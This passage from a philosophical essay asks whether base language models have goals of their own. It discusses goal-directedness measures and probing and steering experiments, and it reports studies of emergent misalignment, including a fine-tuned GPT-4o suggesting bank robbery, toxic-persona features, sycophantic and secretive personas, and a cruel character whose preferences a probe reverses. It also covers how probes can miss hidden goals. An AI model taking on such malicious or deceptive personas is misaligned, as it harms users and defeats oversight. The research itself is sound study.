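| Stories about misers and monks usually go this way | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |

The 0.325 nats equal 0.469 bits, which is the number of bits per dot needed to describe a striped picture in which 10 percent of the dots are wrong. In Dennett's sense, the character's goal is a real pattern with that much noise, but there is no pattern of the network itself wanting money.

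MEG gives the same answer. The network scores 0 when the measured outcome is money alone. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes its goal from an instruction, MEG captures its full goal-directedness only if the measured outcome includes the instruction. If we include the prompt, so that money counts as good in a miser's story and bad in a monk's, the score rises to 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

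The choice of prompts can make the result misleading. With monk prompts only, the unsigned version of MEG gives a score of 0.368 for money, the same as for the miser, although the monk avoids money. With nine miser prompts for every monk prompt, the network takes the money 82 percent of the time. The hypothesis "the network wants money" then has a log loss of only 0.471 nats and scores 0.222. The same network now looks greedy because most of the prompts are about a miser. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the score depends on which situations the system is in.

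The last two rows of the table are harder to deal with because they tie. If human authors have misers take the purse 90 percent of the time, knowing how such stories go predicts the network as well as knowing what misers want. One way to break the tie is to test scenes with few precedents. Suppose the miser can earn a coin by holding a stranger's umbrella through a hailstorm. Hardly anyone remembers a story like that, but anyone who knows he wants money can guess that he will hold the umbrella. A table of story frequencies would need a new entry for every such scene, whereas the same goal can be used to predict all of them.

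This is an advantage over a table of frequencies, but not much of one over the design stance as a whole. A reader who wants to guess how an author would write the umbrella scene will also start from what the miser wants, since the author presumably did too. The description of the text therefore already includes the character's goal, and nothing in the example requires us to add a goal of the network.

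### The case for wants in language models

Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists have grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (how many circumstances it makes predictions about) and its tractability (how easily someone can derive those predictions). The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but weak, because it gives no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. Atomic physics would describe a friend who likes coffee more accurately than an account of her desires would, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want a cup.

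They apply this to a language model that is told Lu is a professor of French history. When asked about Lu, it might write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the training text, the prediction objective and the resulting weights would be correct but very hard to use. Saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor gives most of the same predictions with almost no effort. This works even when the model makes something up. If it writes, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will later say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

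Lederman and Mahowald accept that a system can seem to have beliefs when another explanation of its outputs is better. The chatbot ELIZA might convince someone in an hour's conversation that it had beliefs, but describing it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Simple word-frequency models also lack beliefs on this view, because it is fairly easy to explain why they produced a given word. But people shiver and make slips of the tongue and still have beliefs, so a language model can have lapses and still have them too.

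Their definition of a language model covers any model trained on human text that writes fluent and partly new text, so the argument extends to base models. But for base models, it supports only a belief within one text. Another prompt could make Lu a plumber, and the same network would give Lu a van and a set of wrenches. The belief about French history explains only one run well. The mechanical account of weights and training also may not be the right alternative to compare it with. "Texts that introduce a French history professor go on to describe one" is nearly as easy to use as attributing a belief, and it gives the same predictions about Lu.

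Lederman and Mahowald also take a model's use of a new name as some evidence that models have intentions. They asked a model for a story featuring a new name for a historical figure, and "Marion Starlight" apparently came to refer to Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. A photocopy of the name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because people already used the name for him, but no human author had ever used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If the name refers to him, either something about the model supplied the intention or the standard theory needs revising.

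Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they think language models can't plausibly have them and conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning. Someone who finds "Marion Starlight" obviously meaningful will be inclined to attribute the intentions to the model, and someone sure that the model has none can deny that it has literal meaning. For a base model, the intention could instead belong to the story's implied author, who has decided to call Robespierre something else.

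### When the goal changes with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires require. Their discussion of action is mainly about chatbots, so what they say about goals may not fully apply to base models.

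Goldstein and Levinstein first consider whether producing text can count as action, and answer that much human action is now textual. In games of cooperation studied by Mei and colleagues, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 offered the other player more money after it had played the recipient's role. More recent coding agents write a plan, carry it out over many steps and revise it when tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behavior is naturally described in terms of desires and intentions. But they also observe that the user supplies the goal, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that pretraining, post-training and the prompt may produce competing tendencies rather than one coherent set of desires. A base model has no post-training to add competing tendencies, but it also has nothing to keep its tendencies consistent across prompts.

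They consider instability potentially the most serious objection. A small change to the prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using many different means to one end. They offer two replies and consider both worth developing.

According to the separate-agents reply, each session produces a new agent. If a user asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent has the goal of winning at chess and no goal involving poetry, and its behavior still makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. Orseau and colleagues found something similar with a triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single goal took 92.1 nats, worse than the 64.5 for describing it as a device. When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description took only 30.3.

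If we attribute a new goal in every session, though, our description of the outputs has to include which goal it is. Suppose we know only that a character is a miser or a monk, and that both are equally likely. Specifying which one takes 0.693 nats, and each choice then takes 0.368 fewer nats to describe than it would if we were guessing, so attributing the goal shortens the total description from the second choice on. If there were 1,000 equally likely goals, specifying one would take 6.9 nats, and at the same saving per choice it would take 19 choices to make up for that. A base model's prompt usually reveals the character's goal, so we don't need extra nats to specify it, which is why the attribution works so well for the miser. Without such a hint, a goal attributed to a few lines of text explains very little.

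A session is also the wrong unit for a base model, because David and Linda share a session just as they share one of Chalmers's threads. The reply works better if each character counts as a separate agent. Even then, it is unclear how to interpret the one monk in ten who takes the purse. He may want money, or he may want to stay poor and have had a lapse.

Experimenters could test this by continuing the story until the monk finds a second purse. If monks who took the first purse take the second no more often than other monks, the first theft was noise. If they nearly always take it, the random draw has settled on a corrupt monk, whose later choices reveal a goal. We would expect a good predictor to come closer to the second result, because in human stories a monk who steals once is more likely to steal again. So the separate-agents reply can be right about a base model, but it implies that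 the goals belong to the characters and not to the network.

According to the hidden-goal reply, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the model's unstable outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model with such a goal may say things it doesn't believe, so contradictory answers would be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. This is somewhat plausible for a chatbot, because human raters reward it for pleasing them. It is much less plausible for a base model, because pretraining never rewarded it for pleasing anyone and its prompt may not involve a user.

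Other hidden goals are possible. Someone could say that the network always wants to give readers what they expect, which would explain both the miser and the monk. But this predicts the same 0.9 and 0.1 as "stories usually go this way", at the same cost, so the word "wants" adds nothing to the predictions. (Predicting the next token is a hidden goal of the same sort, and it needs a discussion of its own.)

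A hidden goal would explain something only if it predicted a departure from ordinary text. Suppose human authors' misers and monks take the purse 90 and 10 percent of the time, while the network's characters do so 95 and 18 percent of the time. Adding a standing pull toward money to the description would then save about 0.023 nats per choice compared with using the human frequencies alone. The pattern is so faint that it would take around 130 choices for the evidence to favor the pull by 20 to 1. It would still be the right kind of evidence that the network has a goal, once experimenters had ruled out temperature, confusion between genres and mismatched text as causes. Contradictory answers alone are not the right kind of evidence, because a network with no hidden goal would give them too.

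### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these measures can be objective. Some of their objections are technical and specific to MEG. For example, if there is no cheese in the mouse's grid, no strategy is better than any other, so every strategy is optimal, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

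MacDermott and colleagues can answer with their proof that the score for an outcome the system can't affect is always 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid. They take the result to show only that all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the absent cheese, which leaves open whether the mouse is pursuing it.

They are right that the score can't separate a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't care. But MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that some set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't have to mean a lack of goal-directedness. MEG should therefore be 0 in an empty grid, where the mouse has no way to show what it wants. To tell the two mice apart, we would have to put some cheese in the grid.

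In another variation, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In their view, whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we draw the diagram and what we mean by affecting an outcome, since its choices lead through different states but these have the same utility.

If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the diagram makes no difference. Every imaginary mouse reaches the hole, so the most random of them moves at random and the score is 0. The score can rise above 0 only if the experimenters also count something the mouse does control, such as how long it survives. The result therefore depends on which variables they choose, although the formula gives a definite answer once they have chosen. Stories raise the same difficulty. If every choice in a tragedy leads to ruin, we can't infer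 from the hero's ruin whether he wanted it, but we may be able to infer from his choices what else he wanted.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure by Everitt and colleagues, which compares a model's performance with its ability, could in theory handle such cases. But if nothing the system does affects the outcome, its best possible score equals its score from acting at random, and the formula divides by zero, which again means the situation is useless as a test.

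### How finely to describe a goal

The other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a set of statements describes one goal, adding a statement describes a more specific one, and they see no general way to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. They also ask about outcomes that resemble or follow from each other. For example, would a mouse that wants to obtain cheese be satisfied with legally owning it?

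An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. An agent in a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the goal they had set fell as the goal grew, because more policies reach a larger goal and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score stayed high when they allowed other utility functions, because the best policy went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares described the behavior better than the full goal the policy was optimal for.

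Experimenters can rule out some descriptions of the miser's goal by offering him a choice between gold and a larger sum in banknotes, or between getting richer and ruining a rival. However many choices they offer, there will always be finer descriptions that fit the results equally well. Which of these we use hardly matters if they give the same predictions in every situation that anyone cares about, but it matters a great deal if their predictions differ in a situation that nobody has tested.

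Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures treat one agent at a time. They add to the example a second mouse that wants the same cheese. If the second mouse sees the first walk away, it must decide whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse can reason about that decision. Standard game theory can handle such cases only with strong assumptions, and the calculations grow quickly. The same problem arises in every scene a base model writes about David and Linda, since David's best move depends on what he thinks Linda suspects.

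They conclude from this that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A measurement shows how well a particular formal model fits a system, so a different model could give a different answer. Several intentional descriptions may be equally valid, each in its own context. They still accept the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They recommend studying goal-directed behavior in AI systems through realistic simulations with several agents.

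### What the observer doesn't choose

Dennett's account of real patterns offers a reply. An observer chooses what to record, which descriptions to compare and how much noise to tolerate, but not which description then predicts best. In the example with equal numbers of misers and monks, "the network wants money" predicts worse than "the character wants what the prompt implies" by an average of 0.368 nats per choice. After 20 choices, that typically gives odds of more than 1,500 to 1 in favor of the second description, regardless of the observer's views about minds. Similarly, the stripes in a picture make a shorter description of it possible, even if an observer chooses not to use them.

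I should not overstate this reply on Dennett's behalf.

Dennett accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same behavior, perhaps a simple one with a lot of noise and a complicated one with less, and that both can make money betting on the patterns they see. Davidson had compared the differences between good interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that record the same temperatures. Dennett thought the differences could go deeper, so that two interpretations might attribute different beliefs to someone, and even predict different behavior, without any further fact to make one of them correct.

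Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the test doesn't produce a single true list of a system's goals. They overreach if they mean that the results are up to the observer, because most descriptions clearly explain the outputs worse than others do. For the network that writes misers and monks, a goal of getting money explains the outputs worse than the alternatives under any fair mix of the two prompts. The miser's desire for money and the way authors write about misers explain the miser outputs equally well, and more outputs of the same kind won't settle which explanation is better. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining the algorithms inside a network could reveal which outcomes it is directed toward, and that the findings could hold up better in new situations, though in 2024 they thought such methods were still at an early stage.

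## Looking for a goal inside the network

The network's activations might show whether the miser's desire for money explains the stories about him better than authors' habits do. If the network keeps track of what the miser wants and works out how he could get it, some internal state should represent the money and steer the story toward it. There needn't be any such state if the network instead pieces the story together from phrases that tend to occur near the word "miser".

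### What makes a state a desire

Representationalist philosophers hold that to want something is to have an internal state that represents it and functions as a desire. Jerry Fodor thought of these states as sentences in a language of thought. Philosophers often explain his view by imagining a mind with a "belief box" and a "desire box". If the sentence "I am off the island" is in the castaway's belief box, he thinks he has been rescued, but if it is in his desire box, he looks for a ship. A sentence is in the desire box if the rest of the mind uses it as a desire, wherever in the brain it is stored.

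This standard is stricter than the interpretationist one. On this view, a system that behaved exactly as if it wanted rescue would still lack the desire if nothing inside it represented rescue.

Goldstein and Levinstein review several accounts of what it takes for a state to stand for something. Fred Dretske thought the state has to carry information about a fact, meaning that in normal background conditions the probability of the fact, given the state, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of the fact. Fodor also required that the state help cause behavior. Researchers can check for information with a probe and for causal influence with an intervention. In one of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes then used the network's activations to classify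 each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

Goals don't fit Dretske's account so easily, because the outcome a goal is about usually hasn't happened yet. A state that was active only once the castaway had been rescued would detect the rescue rather than represent his goal of being rescued. A probe can look for information about which outcome the character wants, and the text may reveal that long before the outcome happens.

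### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective has to correct his list, while the shopper has to change what is in his basket. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

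The philosopher Michael Smith (1987) described the difference between beliefs and desires by what happens to each when it doesn't match the world. A castaway's belief that a ship is coming tends to disappear when he sees an empty horizon, but his desire for a ship tends to persist and lead him to gather more firewood. Experimenters can use this difference by creating a mismatch and watching what happens to the state.

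A base model complicates matters because its outputs become part of the text it is predicting. During pretraining, an internal state that represents an upcoming word is a forecast of what some author wrote. If the forecast is wrong, training changes the weights, not the text, just as the detective would correct his list. During sampling, the same state helps produce the word, so it looks more like the shopper's list, which guides what he buys.

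The best-known example is a rhyme experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). The researchers gave the post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the network began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the network wrote a line that led up to "green".

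So a state that represented a later word influenced the words before it. This is a small example of what a representational test looks for, and a probe alone couldn't have shown it. But the outcome is only the end of a line, and the state representing it lasts for only one run. The experiment didn't test a base model, though one may well do something similar, since thinking of the rhyme early makes rhyming verse easier to predict.

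It also leaves open whether the state was a forecast or an aim. Suppose the experimenters write the line themselves up to "His hunger had become a daily". If the state for "rabbit" is a forecast, a state for "habit" should replace it at once. If it is an aim, it should persist, and the network should find a way to end the line with "rabbit" anyway. We would expect a network trained only on prediction to switch to "habit", because poets who have written "a daily" seldom end the line with "rabbit".

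### How to search for a goal

To look for the castaway's goal in a base model, experimenters start with pairs of diaries that differ in the goal and in as little else as possible. In one diary, the man longs for rescue. In the other, he is a fugitive who dreads being found. Both mention ships, fires and wet wood equally often, and ideally only one sentence differs. The experimenters record the network's activations at a later sentence that is identical in both diaries, and they train a probe to tell which diary the activations came from:

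$$\hat g = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a direction the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and a positive score $\hat g$ means the man wants to be rescued.

The probe may have learned something much simpler than the goal, such as whether the word "rescue" appeared earlier. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how easily this happens. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probes on some negated sentences.

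The experimenters should therefore include some diaries in which the man "no longer wished to stay hidden", and others that never name the goal, so the reader must infer it from what he does. They should also train a second probe on a model that only encodes the content of text. If that probe does just as well, the original one may be detecting the topic rather than the goal.

Next comes the intervention. The experimenters add the direction to the activations while the network continues the fugitive's diary:

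$$x' = x + c\,w$$

The number $c$ sets the strength. Adding $cw$ necessarily raises the probe's score by $c$ times the squared length of $w$, so a higher score is not evidence of a goal. The test is whether the fugitive starts to signal to ships, using whatever means the story offers instead of just repeating the word "rescue". Adding a random direction of the same length should not have this effect.

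Finally, the experimenters test the same direction on other prompts. If it also separates prisoners who hope for release from prisoners who don't, it stands for something more general than leaving an island. If it is active and pushes the text toward rescue even when the prompt is a tide table, it starts to look like a goal of the network.

### Standards for belief, adapted to goals

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They propose these conditions only for belief, and some apply to goals better than others.

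Accuracy requires that the state be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A goal can't be accurate in this sense. If the castaway's desire for rescue matched the world, he would already have been rescued. A test for goals has to check instead whether the state agrees with independent evidence of what the system pursues, such as the choices the castaway makes when the obstacles change. The representational test therefore depends partly on the behavioral one.

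The coherence requirement for beliefs applies only partly to goals. Rewording a diary shouldn't change the goal that the probe finds, just as rewording a sentence shouldn't change the belief. But desire doesn't follow the logic of belief. Anyone who believes "A and B" is committed to believing A, whereas the castaway may want to burn his last wood and be seen by a ship without wanting to burn his last wood. We can still require that preferences not be circular.

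Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement mostly for practical reasons, since a state that researchers had to find again for every topic would be of little use. The requirement matters more for goals. A state that represents survival in sea stories but nothing in hospital dramas can hardly be the network's standing goal of survival, although the network might have a separate state for the characters in each story.

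The use criterion requires the model to use the state as a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, experimenters alter a model's internal representation of whether "umbrellas help keep people dry" is true, and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain. Making a system's beliefs false should generally make it worse at whatever it does, whereas changing its goal should redirect its skill without reducing it. If an intervention turns the castaway into a treasure hunter, he should be as good at digging as he was at signaling. If he becomes confused instead, the experimenters have damaged something other than his goal.

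Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also have to be stable over time. Goals do have to be stable, because a state that disappeared at the first obstacle could hardly keep the outputs aimed at anything.

### Representing jealousy without being jealous

Suppose Linda gets the vice-president's job after all and David is jealous. To write him well, the network has to represent his jealousy, including his wish that she lose the job. Suppose also that experimenters find the state that represents this jealousy, it meets all the adapted conditions in David's scenes, and strengthening it makes David more spiteful. They have then found a representation of a goal that steers the text, and it would be natural to conclude that the network wants Linda to fail.

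But a novelist who had no grudge against anyone would need a similar state to write the same scene. A state can represent an outcome and cause David to pursue it because the network is writing what David would do. The representationalist needs to know whether the state is in the network's desire box or David's, and an ordinary probe trained to detect jealousy in a passage can't distinguish the two.

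| Text in which the experimenters look | If the jealousy is represented as David's | If the network acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| David's own lines | Steers him against Linda | Steers him against Linda |
| Linda's lines | May be active, but she defends her own interests | Makes her words help to bring her down |
| Scenes after David has left the story | Fades unless someone remembers him | Keeps turning events against Linda |
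| A report on the firm that never mentions David | Absent | Still slants the report against her |

David's own lines can't separate the two, and Linda's are harder to interpret than they may seem. If she notices that David is jealous, the network has to keep representing his jealousy while she speaks, so finding the state active during her lines proves little. How the state affects what she says is more informative. Linda's reaction to a jealous colleague should serve her own interests. For example, she might keep a record of what he says. If her remarks instead give him evidence to use against her, and the plot gives no reason for it, the state is affecting more than David's behavior.

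Experimenters should also check whether the state represents who is jealous. They can swap the roles, so that David gets the job and Linda is jealous. A probe that gives the same reading for both stories detects only that someone is jealous. To attribute the goal to David, they need a state that changes with the swap, and altering that state must change David's behavior more than Linda's.

Some results suggest that post-trained networks produce their own dialogue using states they learned from characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions. They extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts and found that these directions influenced what the model went on to write. Marks and colleagues report a similar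 result from 2024, in which Templeton and colleagues found features that were active on human-written passages where people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Inserting those features made the Assistant behave the same way. One state can serve for reading about a trait, writing a character who has it and playing an assistant who has it, so these results don't show that the network was secretive when it read about secretive people.

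### An attempt to detect goal-directedness itself

One early study avoided the problem of naming a goal by looking for signs of goal-directedness in general. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed system behaves as though it were maximizing a sparse reward, one that few situations provide. Someone who earns a little at every step can get by without looking ahead, but someone who is paid only at the end of the maze has to plan. They score a way of behaving, $\pi$, by

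$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{dense reward})}$$

and estimate the ratio with a classifier. If both kinds of reward are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives sparse reward a probability of 0.7, then $G$ is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the base model Llama-2-7B on mathematical text. Some copies received the usual loss on every token, and others on only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier trained on the activations of models fine-tuned on one set of problems could still distinguish between these losses in models fine-tuned on another set. It placed the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of more than 70 percent for the every-token loss.

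But all of these copies learned to predict mathematical text. Computing the loss on one token instead of all of them doesn't give a network a distant outcome to plan for, so the classifier may have detected only a trace of the training procedure. Ordinary pretraining scores every token, so a base model would presumably look less goal-directed for that reason alone. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting side effects of fine-tuning and that they have no independent way to know which models are goal-directed.

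The classifiers also failed a check in a simpler setting. The study took programs that had learned to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of each program's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the broken programs about as goal-directed as the working ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates how a classifier can generalize well to new data without measuring what its name suggests.

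### Traits, villains and the Assistant

More recent work has looked for the kind of character that a network is writing. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The researchers have a model answer questions in a way that shows the trait and again in a way that doesn't, and subtract the average activations:

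$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their language and sentence structure. Adding $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait in new text, and subtracting $v$ weakens it. Chen and colleagues used post-trained models from the Qwen and Llama families.

A trait alone isn't a goal. An evil character may want money, revenge or a throne, and the vector for evil doesn't specify which. It describes how a character pursues things, and the same vector could apply to villains whose goals conflict.

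Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a state of this kind without deciding beforehand which trait to look for. They were studying how fine-tuning a model to give bad advice on one narrow subject can also make it recommend crimes and express malice on unrelated ones. They produced this effect in the post-trained GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 questions with incorrect answers on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

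To find what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had increased the most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then added each one to the model's activations and kept the 10 that best controlled the bad behavior.

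The most effective feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. In both cases they limited the change so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

This is good evidence that an internal state for a type of character influences what a post-trained model writes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the suggestion that base models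 acquire these states to predict villains. It isn't evidence that a base model shares the villains' aims, because a network with no aims would need the same states to predict the same stories.

The evidence about base models is more direct for the character at the other end of the scale. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the 275-role experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite. For every role, they asked each of their three post-trained models 240 questions under five instructions, which made 1,200 answers per role. They used another language model to discard answers that weren't in character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the roles. Pushing a model's activations slightly away from the Assistant along this axis made the model more willing to claim to be the character in its instructions. Pushing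 them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. When Lu and colleagues ran the base model on the same answers, its main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical to those of the post-trained version. But the post-trained version had written those answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model would produce the same range of characters by itself. Lu and colleagues also steered pretrained models with the axis, which mainly encouraged helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and discouraged spiritual ones.

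So the axis probably influences which characters a base model writes. The post-trained models also moved along this axis during conversations, for instance when a user was in emotional distress. Their position seems to reflect which character is speaking at the moment, whereas a goal of the network would have to stay the same when the character changed.

### Do characters share a way of wanting?

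Gilg and colleagues come closest to testing this. They asked whether the characters that a network writes share the same internal states for their preferences or have separate ones. They had post-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks to complete, then used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to calculate a value for each of 6,000 tasks from each model's choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations at the end of each task's description.

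On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probes remained accurate on topics left out of training, at 0.83 and 0.87, and beat a similar probe trained on a model that only encodes text.

Those results could still come from a probe that recognizes popular kinds of task. To rule this out, the researchers kept the tasks the same but told Gemma it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. When Gemma was the ordinary Assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When Gemma was Kross, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text-encoding model scored harmful tasks lower with both characters (by 3.23 and 1.01 points), so the reversal doesn't seem to come from the wording of the conversation alone. The result was less clear in Qwen, where the difference shrank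 toward zero but didn't reverse.

The researchers also added the probe's direction to the description of one task and subtracted it from the description of the other. Gemma chose the favored task about 99 percent of the time with one sign and about 1 percent with the other, whereas a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction therefore functions partly like a desire, because it can determine a choice as well as correlate with it.

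It also worked for characters the researchers hadn't trained the probe on. Across six characters, including a power-hungry strategist, a lazy person and Kross, steering moved how often they chose a task from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on average. Without steering, the Assistant's probe predicted each character's preferences better than the Assistant's own preferences did. Kross's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's preferences, but at 0.24 with the probe's predictions.

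The prediction for Kross is weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. The steering results are much more impressive. When the researchers strengthened the direction during open-ended questions, Kross became crueler and a character who liked to disagree became more contrary, but the Assistant didn't become measurably more evil. If the direction stood for some particular outcome, we would expect strengthening it to push all three toward that outcome. It seems to stand for whatever the current character favors.

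This may be because the network has something like a shared desire box with changing contents, where one mechanism turns "this character favors that" into a choice and the prompt determines what the character favors. That supports the varying-goal claim, that each prompt has its own goal. It doesn't support the constant-goal claim, because the mechanism works equally well for helping people and for hurting them. If a base model has the same mechanism, finding it would not be enough to show that the network wants anything.

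The direction may not be specific to desire. In both models, it also separated true statements from false ones, with average scores differing by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When the researchers told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to about −1.8. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, likewise found that many kinds of evaluation vary along one dominant dimension. So the state might mean roughly "the current character would go along with this", and apply to claims as well as tasks. A state that covers both has no clear direction of fit. The steering experiments show that the state can function as a desire when the model has to choose a task, but not that this is its only function.

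Other results suggest that characters share less than the Gemma experiments would imply. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which character is active. Gilg and colleagues found no comparable steering effect in Qwen, although their probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. They suggest that a smaller model may have to fit its characters' preferences into a common space, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, the shared desire box could result from model size rather than from prediction in general.

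None of these choice experiments used a base model. Experimenters could adapt them to one by putting the choice in a story. They could train the probe on what David chooses in one set of stories, then test it on Linda, a monk and a narrator who describes the weather. They could also apply the probe to the coin flip, where the post-trained network favored the Assistant's preferred task in the user's text. If the probe's direction is active when the coin lands, and removing it restores even odds, they will have found the internal state behind that bias.

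### When a probe finds nothing

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common preference beneath all the characters, which one might expect on the shoggoth view. They trained the probe on one character, tested it on another, and checked whether its predictions leaned toward the Assistant's preferences. The predictions leaned mainly toward the preferences of the character in the training data. After allowing for that, they resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than those of several other characters.

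This is some evidence against a network with its own favorite tasks, but it is very little evidence about a network whose goal has nothing to do with choosing between such tasks. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, researchers who use probing assume they can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to search for them, but the goals that worry people most are the ones nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders help a little, because they produce features without a list. But Wang and colleagues still needed a known kind of bad behavior to find the 10 relevant features among 2.1 million.

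A probe can miss even a goal that is on the list. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in the weights and not only in the prompt. When they applied the Assistant's probe to the sadist, the probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's actual preferences. A probe trained on the sadist's own choices reached 0.71, so the information was present, but in a different direction from the one the Assistant's probe used. The first result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the sadist had no internal preferences.

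A probe may also be too simple, like the linear one that could barely read the map of the grid world, or the experimenters may have chosen the wrong layer. An intervention can fail for similar reasons. Qwen's unchanged choices may mean that the network doesn't use the state, or that adding one direction at one layer is the wrong way to alter it.

A negative result becomes more informative if the experimenters first check that their method can succeed. They could fine-tune copies of a base model until the characters survive too often in every genre, as network B's did, and then see whether the probe can tell these copies from unaltered ones. Suppose it detects the pull in 95 percent of the altered copies and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. Someone who thought it equally likely that a new network did or didn't have such a pull should lower the probability from 50 to 5 percent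 when the probe finds nothing:

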